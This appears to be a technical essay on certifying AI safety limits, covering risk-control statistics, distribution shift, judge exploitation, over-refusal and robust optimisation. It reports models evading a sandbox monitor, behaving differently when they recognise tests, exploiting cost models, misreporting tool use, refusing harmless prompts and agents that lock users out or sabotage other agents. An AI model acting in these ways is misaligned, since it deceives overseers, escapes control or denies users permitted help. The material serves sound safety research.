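A team can also adjust a setting around the policy without changing its weights. Suppose a classifier gives each response a harm score, and the system withholds responses that score above $\lambda$. A lower $\lambda$ is safer but withholds more harmless responses. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) states the general problem as using a calibration dataset to find a setting whose expected loss on new cases stays within a chosen limit. In this example, the loss is 1 if the system shows a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

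Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, chooses the highest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{H(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $H(\lambda)$ is the number of harmful responses that the system would show among $n$ calibration cases. The extra 1 treats the next case as if it were harmful. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the probability of showing a harmful response to it is at most $\alpha$. The proof also requires the loss to move in one direction as $\lambda$ changes, which it does here, because raising $\lambda$ can only show more responses.

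That probability is an average over calibration datasets. With 999 cases and a tolerance of 1%, the rule allows nine harmful responses. If the harm scores vary continuously, a team that calibrates once has about a 46% chance of a true rate above 1%, and a 5% chance of a rate above about 1.6%.

Learn then Test controls the failure rate of the system that the team deploys. It treats each candidate setting as unsafe until a test on the data rejects that hypothesis. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 thresholds at $\delta/20$ each, which is equivalent to using a Clopper–Pearson bound with that smaller error probability, and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. If none passes, the system gives no answers. A team can instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, each at the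 full $\delta$, and stop at the first that fails. This is valid because an unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

The stronger guarantee leaves less room for failures in the same 999 cases:

| Method, with $\alpha$ = 1% | Harmful responses allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | The rate is at most 1% on average over calibrations |
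| Learn then Test, fixed order, $\delta$ = 5% | 4 | At most a 5% chance that the chosen setting exceeds 1% |
| Learn then Test, 20 settings at $\delta/20$ | 1 | The same |

The second kind of guarantee is usually the relevant one for a single deployment of a safety filter. Learn then Test also does not require the loss to be monotonic, so the candidates can be 20 saved versions of a policy instead of 20 thresholds. It can handle several limits at once, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) explains for an audio system. A team could require at most 1% harmful responses shown and at most 10% of harmless ones withheld, and keep only settings that pass both tests.

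Recent work on language models mostly uses these methods to decide when a system may answer. *ThinkJev* applies fixed-order testing to a model's quick answers, with limits of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) limits the share of cases a model marks negative that are actually positive, and uses one dataset to fit the scores and another to certify the threshold. Both papers limit an error rate within a selected group of cases. Such a rate can either rise or fall as the threshold increases, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply.

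An overall limit on errors can also hide frequent errors in a dangerous category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers agents that call tools, such as one for sending email. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably affect the body of an email but should never set the recipient. If recipients make up 2% of the fields an agent fills in, an overall limit of 1% would allow half of the recipients to be wrong. The paper's method sets a separate threshold and limit for each kind of field, and pools the rarest kinds because they have too few examples to certify separately. In tests with six language models, it kept to these limits more consistently than the alternatives, including under gradual drift and adaptive attacks, although its formal guarantee requires exchangeable data or recalibration.

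Even then, the guarantee holds only on average within each category. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for every individual situation are generally impossible with finite data. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that filtering out doubtful claims often leaves a response incomplete or unhelpful, and proposes shifting the model's output probabilities toward reliable responses instead.

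### Prompts that change after the test

All these guarantees assume that deployment resembles the test. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption and mention users who rephrase requests to avoid detection.

OpenAI has measured the error in pre-release estimates of how often a model misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last reply with one from a new model, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 over several releases in the GPT-5 series.

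The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2. A confidence bound would not have covered the actual rate, since two cases in 100,000 replayed messages, for example, give an upper limit of only 6.3 per 100,000.

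Differences between the replay system and the one that served users contributed more to the largest errors than changed prompts did. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, much of the error remained. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team that expects a shift of that size could test against a limit 2.5 times stricter. For a limit of 0.1%, the stricter limit is 0.04%, which requires 7,488 trials without a failure. The factor of 2.5 comes from a few similar releases, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would hold after a major change in what a model can do.

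OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### Users who search for failures

Attackers choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random. Even an unskilled attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts against a policy with a 0.1% failure rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker can search for prompts on which the policy nearly always fails, and then share them.

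The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the safeguards of every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Its testers had taken minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, in one model generation and several hours in a later one. For jailbreaks, the hours of expert effort needed to cause a failure are more informative than the failure rate on sampled prompts.

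### Errors in judging the responses

A test counts only the failures that its judge detects. If a cost model misses 20% of harmful responses at random, a certified upper bound of 0.1% on the harm rate becomes 0.125%, which is easy to allow for. But a policy trained against a cost model may learn to produce the responses that the model misses. The test could then miss nearly all the remaining harm, and more trials would not reveal it. The final judge should therefore be different from the one used in training, and people should check a random sample of the responses it labels safe.

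False alarms can make a safe policy fail the test. If the judge flags 0.5% of harmless responses, a safe policy will have about 15 apparent failures in 3,000 trials, too many to show that its failure rate is below 0.1%. So people have to review the flagged responses before the team computes the bound.

Agents can also take harmful actions that an automated judge does not notice. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI ran an experiment in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with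 less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Systems that recognize tests

Test results are weak evidence about deployment if the policy behaves differently when it recognizes a test. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a policy did this equally often and, as a worst case, never failed in those runs, only 120 of 3,000 trials would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. With no failures, 120 trials support an upper limit of 2.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for 3,000. If the policy recognized every test case, no number of trials could establish a limit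 for deployment.

Models that consider whether they are being tested do not necessarily behave differently, and the evidence on the effect is mixed. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

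Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A test can therefore make a policy look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a team cannot correct for the policy recognizing the test by adding a fixed margin.

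Developers often report how frequently a model recognizes tests but not how much this changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema says it gave little indication of how behaviour had changed. A direct way to measure the effect is to run the same cases with and without cues that suggest a test, as peralice did.

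Tests built from real conversations are harder for models to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. Newer models may be better at telling replayed conversations from real ones, so a team has to repeat this comparison for each model.

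After release, a team can apply the same test to a random sample of live conversations, as Williams and colleagues do to check their forecasts. If the team releases the policy to a small group of users first, it can review the first 3,000 sampled conversations before expanding access. The prompts are real, so there is no artificial test for the policy to recognize, but the early users may differ from later ones, and any failures affect real people.

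## Telling a meaningful constraint from unnecessary caution

A policy that passes its safety test fails rarely, but the test does not show why. The constraint may have removed the harm it targets. It may also have had no effect, or have made the policy so timid that it avoids harm by doing very little. Five checks help a reviewer tell these cases apart:

| Check | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
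| Does the cost track the harm? | People who cannot see the scores agree with them as often after training as before | The measured cost falls, but people find as much harm as before |
| Is the constraint active at the end of training? | The cost is at its limit and the multiplier is steady and positive | The multiplier is zero, or it keeps rising while the cost stays over the limit |
| Does loosening the tolerance matter? | Failures and reward both rise | The failure rate is the same at every tolerance |
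| Is the policy still useful? | Harmful answers fall by a much larger share than helpful ones | Both fall together, or the robot stands still |
| Does the ambiguity set contain an observed shift? | The shift is inside the set, and the set's worst case is not much worse | The shift is outside, or the worst case is many times worse |

### When the cost model stops measuring harm

A policy can learn to produce harmful responses that its cost model misses, and the constraint then looks strict but restrains the policy very little. People therefore have to judge responses from the trained policy as well as the original one.

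*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses (11.2%) that people had labelled harmful. It never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident errors were the kind a policy can exploit.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against Jev with two rewards. The first was Jev's probability that the response was safe. The second was a yes-or-no reward, equal to 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below one half and 0 otherwise, which amounts to the failure indicator in a chance constraint. A separate model looked for harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. These fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main run with the probability reward, but rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two seeds with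 the yes-or-no reward. The success rate of HarmBench attacks still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a team that looked only at this benchmark would have approved the policy.

A likely reason is that a response with a 49% probability of harm earns the full yes-or-no reward, so the reward provides no incentive to make it safer. A graded surrogate, such as the hinge, keeps rewarding reductions in that probability until it is some distance below the threshold. Some of a surrogate's extra caution can therefore be useful when the harm score is learned.

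The size of the effect is uncertain because the model used to detect missed harm also makes mistakes. In an audit of two runs with the probability reward, human annotators judged harmful only 13.3% of the responses that this model had marked as unsafe or controversial and Jev had confidently passed. The two annotators also often disagreed with each other. Replacing Jev with a stronger model would not have solved the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten responses that Jev had confidently passed and people had finally labelled harmful.

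Other kinds of judge have the same weakness. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, using a language model to judge their answers without seeing the correct ones. The judge accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems rose by at most four percentage points in any of 12 combinations of model and judge. Weaker judges tended to be fooled more. Training on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by only 5.4 points, so there was little to gain, but the rise in acceptance was still misleading.

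The judgments used for this check have to be new. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

If the check fails, the team can add the new judgments to the cost model's training data and train again. In simulations of repeated RLHF, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that exploitation of the reward model shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and exploitation never disappeared.

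Cost models can also flag safe responses as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute some of these errors in Safe RLHF's cost model to its training on pairs of responses, which requires it to score one as more harmful even when both are harmless. For example, it gave a safe reply about a jailbreak scene in a book a cost of 0.80, well inside the unsafe range.

### Whether the constraint has any effect

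At the end of training, a reviewer should check both the cost and the multiplier. If the cost is below its limit and the multiplier has fallen to zero, the constraint no longer affects the updates. The policy may be safe because of its training data or its starting point. Retraining without the constraint shows whether it mattered earlier.

A steady, positive multiplier gives the increase in the best reward for each extra unit of budget. In the earlier example, which mixed a policy with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50 with one that had zero for both, raising the budget from 25 to 30 raises the best reward from 5 to 6. That is 0.2 per unit, which matches the multiplier. For a neural network the multiplier is only a rough local estimate of this gain, but if it is close to zero, loosening the limit slightly will gain little.

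The team should test the tolerance separately by training at, say, 1%, 5% and 20%. The failure rate should rise with the tolerance, even if a surrogate keeps it below the tolerance. In Entesari and Fazlyab's fine-tuning experiments, changing the tolerance twentyfold barely affected the harm rate. Such a result is convincing only with enough runs. Their main experiment had a standard deviation of 3.2 points in harm between seeds. With that much variation and three seeds per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a real difference of five points could easily go unnoticed.

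### Refusing more without becoming much safer

Random refusal is a useful baseline for judging whether a policy has learned anything about harm. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous prompts and refuses 5% of harmless ones. If it also refused 40% of the requests it would otherwise answer, chosen at random, harmful answers would fall to 6% and refusals of harmless prompts would rise to 43%. If training under a constraint does no better than this, the policy has not learned from it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The tightened policies on the robot navigation tasks did worse still, losing almost all their reward while remaining unsafe.

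Lee and colleagues' probability reward had very different effects on two models. The table uses OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and gives both seeds:

| Model | Successful HarmBench attacks | Harmless borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 4.0% and 15.3% | 25.6% and 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 24.0% | 17.9% |
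| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 5.3% and 4.7% | 47.8% and 76.9% |

Llama became safer and refused fewer harmless prompts. In Qwen's second run, successful attacks fell by 80%, but the share of borderline prompts it answered fell by 72%, from 82.1% to 23.1%. On these prompts, Qwen did little better than refusing at random. It did distinguish easier cases, since its refusals of safe prompts in XSTest, another benchmark, rose only from 8.4% to 20.8%.

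Adding a reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts repaired part of the damage. A judge preferred the trained Qwen model's answers to the original's in 44% and 47% of comparisons, up from 17% and 20% without the reward. Even with the reward, the model refused 70% of the borderline prompts in one run and 27% in the other.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains why such refusals occur. Safety training often pairs refusals with harmful requests that also contain harmless wording. The model learns to associate some of that wording with refusing, and then refuses harmless requests that share it. The paper's method accounts for these triggers during safety training, and it improved the balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions.

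Refusing often does not make a model safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation ($r = -0.032$) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
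| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did better than Airavata on both measures, so at least some of Airavata's refusals were not needed for safety. But the models differ in many ways besides their caution, so the lack of correlation does not mean that one model can become safer without refusing more. The Llama and Qwen results show that this has to be measured for each model.

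### The dispute over divergence balls

A team can check the ambiguity set against a shift that has already happened, such as the change in traffic between two quarters, by measuring the shift with the same divergence or distance that defines the set. If the shift lies outside the set, the guarantee does not cover even this past change. If it lies inside, the team can compare the policy's actual failure rate after the shift with the worst-case rate over the set.

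Even a divergence ball of the right size may not change which policy training selects. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that when each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over the ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error, up to the point where the worst case reaches 100%. For example, in a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1, a policy that fails 2% of the time has a worst-case failure rate of 10.9%, and one that fails 3% of the time has a worst-case rate of 13.3%, so minimizing either the ordinary or the worst-case rate selects the first policy.

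Classifiers are usually trained on a smooth loss instead of by counting errors, but Hu and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem with robust training. If the model can represent any function, minimizing the robust loss still gives the best classifier for the training distribution. For more limited models that output a single number, including neural networks, any solution to the robust problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss gives more weight to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, but does not generally make the error rate more robust.

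For a chance constraint, adding the ambiguity ball has exactly the same effect as setting a stricter tolerance without it. Neither directs training toward the failures most likely to become common. If two policies both fail 1% of the time, one only on security questions and the other evenly across all topics, they have the same worst-case failure rate over the ball, even if security questions are about to triple.

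The argument does not extend to costs that vary in severity. Suppose one policy always incurs a cost of 12, while another incurs a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second has the lower mean cost, 10, but its worst-case mean in a chi-square ball of radius 0.1 is 19.5, compared with 12 for the first, so the ranking reverses. Hu and colleagues make a similar exception for regression, where training and testing use the same loss, though they warn that outliers can then dominate.

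Later evidence on real data has mostly supported the criticism. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports earlier findings that DRO with chi-square, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein sets was ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concludes that better accuracy on the original distribution is likely to improve accuracy after a shift, although it also describes combining Group DRO with better networks as promising. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that ordinary training tends to cope with moderate shifts in problems with many constraints. Constraints that permit few solutions leave less room to fit the quirks of a sample, so a tightly constrained policy may need a smaller ball, or none.

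Hu and colleagues' remedy is to assume some structure in the shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds the set from the changes expected in a particular task, both in the inputs and in how outcomes depend on them.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give a more favourable account of Wasserstein balls. They bound the extra loss after a shift by the sum of a term for the part of the shift that the ball does not cover, a penalty that grows with the radius, and a remainder independent of the radius. If the real shift has size 0.5 and the radius is 0.2, the first term is proportional to 0.3 instead of 0.5. The ball helps only when this reduction exceeds the penalty.

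One analysis favours DRO when a team knows how large a shift will be but not its direction. If the team knows the direction but may badly underestimate the size, robust satisficing can do better. In this method, the team sets an acceptable loss on the nominal distribution rather than a radius, and training minimizes how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the nominal one.

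### How layers of caution compound

A constraint can be stricter than intended because of the surrogate, the ambiguity set, or the confidence required of the final test. Suppose costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the team wants at most 5% of outcomes to exceed the threshold even if the distribution shifts within a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1.

The ball reduces the nominal tolerance to about 0.27%. A normal variable exceeds 2.78 with this probability, so the mean cost has to be 2.78 below the threshold. If the team trains with CVaR at the same tolerance, the margin grows to

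$$\frac{\varphi(2.78)}{0.0027} \approx 3.08,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The probability of exceeding 3.08 is 0.10%, about a fiftieth of the 5% that the team set out to allow.

Confirming a failure rate of at most 0.27% with 95% confidence takes at least 1,114 trials without a failure. A policy that fails 0.10% of the time passes this test less than a third of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a policy must fail no more than 0.0095% of the time.

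| Requirement | Margin | Failure rate | Times stricter than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 1.645 | 5% | 1 |
| With the ball | 2.78 | 0.27% | 19 |
| With the ball and CVaR | 3.08 | 0.10% | 49 |
| With a 90% chance of passing the smallest test | 3.73 | 0.0095% | 530 |

The order of the calculations also affects the failure rate. If the team limits the worst-case CVaR over the ball at a tolerance of 5%, instead of the ordinary CVaR at 0.27%, the rate falls to about 0.04% before any test.

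A team can remove this slack one layer at a time, measuring failures and usefulness after each change. The surrogate is a good place to start because its slack adds no protection the team asked for, unless the severity of failures matters. Raising the CVaR tolerance from 0.27% to 0.70% brings the failure rate back to 0.27%. The team then needs fresh data to show that the limit is met, as with Nemirovski and Shapiro's portfolio.

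The ambiguity set usually adds the most caution. If every cost rises by 0.45 standard deviations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is also 0.1, but a nominal failure rate of 1.8% is enough to keep failures at 5% after the shift. A team whose past shifts looked like this could use the 1.8% limit instead of the ball. The ball's worst case, a surge in failures with little other change, is unlikely in ordinary drift but plausible in an attack, so a team that expects attackers has more reason to keep the ball.

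A larger test removes much of the remaining slack. With 3,000 trials and a limit of 1.8%, the test can allow 42 failures, and a policy with a failure rate of 1.2% passes about nine times in ten. After all three changes, the policy's failure rate can be over 100 times what the last row of the table permits and still be at most 5% after the shift the team expects.

### The price of robustness

Whether the remaining caution is worthwhile depends on how much usefulness it costs. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim studied this trade-off for linear problems in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Suppose a planner packs items of uncertain weight and must not exceed a capacity $b$. Item $j$ has an expected weight $a_j$, may weigh up to $\hat a_j$ more or less, and $x_j$ is 1 if the planner packs it and 0 otherwise. Assuming the highest weight for every item is safe but wasteful. Bertsimas and Sim let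 the planner assume that at most $\Gamma$ items reach their highest weight:

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{|S| \le \Gamma} \sum_{j \in S} \hat a_j x_j \le b.$$

If the weights vary independently and symmetrically, the probability of exceeding the capacity is at most about $1 - \Phi\big((\Gamma-1)/\sqrt n\big)$, where $n$ is the number of uncertain weights and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With 200 items, protecting against deviations in only about 24 of the weights is enough to keep this probability to about 5%.

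"The Price of Robustness" gives an example of packing 200 items whose weights are uncertain. Protecting against every item reaching its maximum weight lowered the value of the packed items by 5.5%. Protecting against about 37 items doing so lowered it by only 1.5% and kept the probability of overload below 0.6%. A reviewer can ask for a model's usefulness to be measured at several levels of protection, to see where further caution starts to sacrifice too much of it. But such a small loss is enough only when the uncertainties are independent. A single jailbreak can defeat many of a model's safeguards at once, in which case protection against a few separate failures is worth much less than the paper's formula suggests.

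### When extra caution is worth its price

Some harms justify more caution than the measured failure rate requires. The team can later relax a limit that is too strict, but if a harm is irreversible, tightening a loose limit afterward won't undo it. Extra caution also makes sense when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, because no practical test would show that a limit was too loose.

Suppose the probability that an AI system gives a harmful answer to some kind of request is somewhere between 0.001% and 1%, and a harmful answer does 10,000 units of damage. The expected damage from answering is then between 0.1 and 100 units. If refusing does the user 1 unit of damage, then refusing is sensible even though it may be unnecessary, because it is at most 0.9 units worse than answering, while answering could be 99 units worse than refusing.

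If a refusal causes a loss of 200 units, the conclusion reverses, because answering is better at every probability in the range. The loss could be that large for someone who urgently needs medical information. Such a refusal can't always be reversed, because the person may not be able to wait for a better policy. However, under the yes-or-no reward, Lee and colleagues found the clearest rise in missed harm on medical and mental-health prompts, so a team can't simply exempt these prompts from the constraint. The team needs people with medical knowledge to judge both the answers and the refusals.

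Unnecessary refusals also affect some people more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark. It refused 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. An average refusal rate would hide these differences, so the check on usefulness should cover different groups of users and topics separately.

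An agent's refusal can itself do damage. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) describes agents that locked a user out of their own system or wrote memory files to stop other agents from finishing a task. It argues that an agent should only stop and tell the user, and leave any further measures to the company that provides it. If the cost function counts only harm to third parties, these actions have zero cost and the constraint does not prevent them, so it should also count harm to the user.
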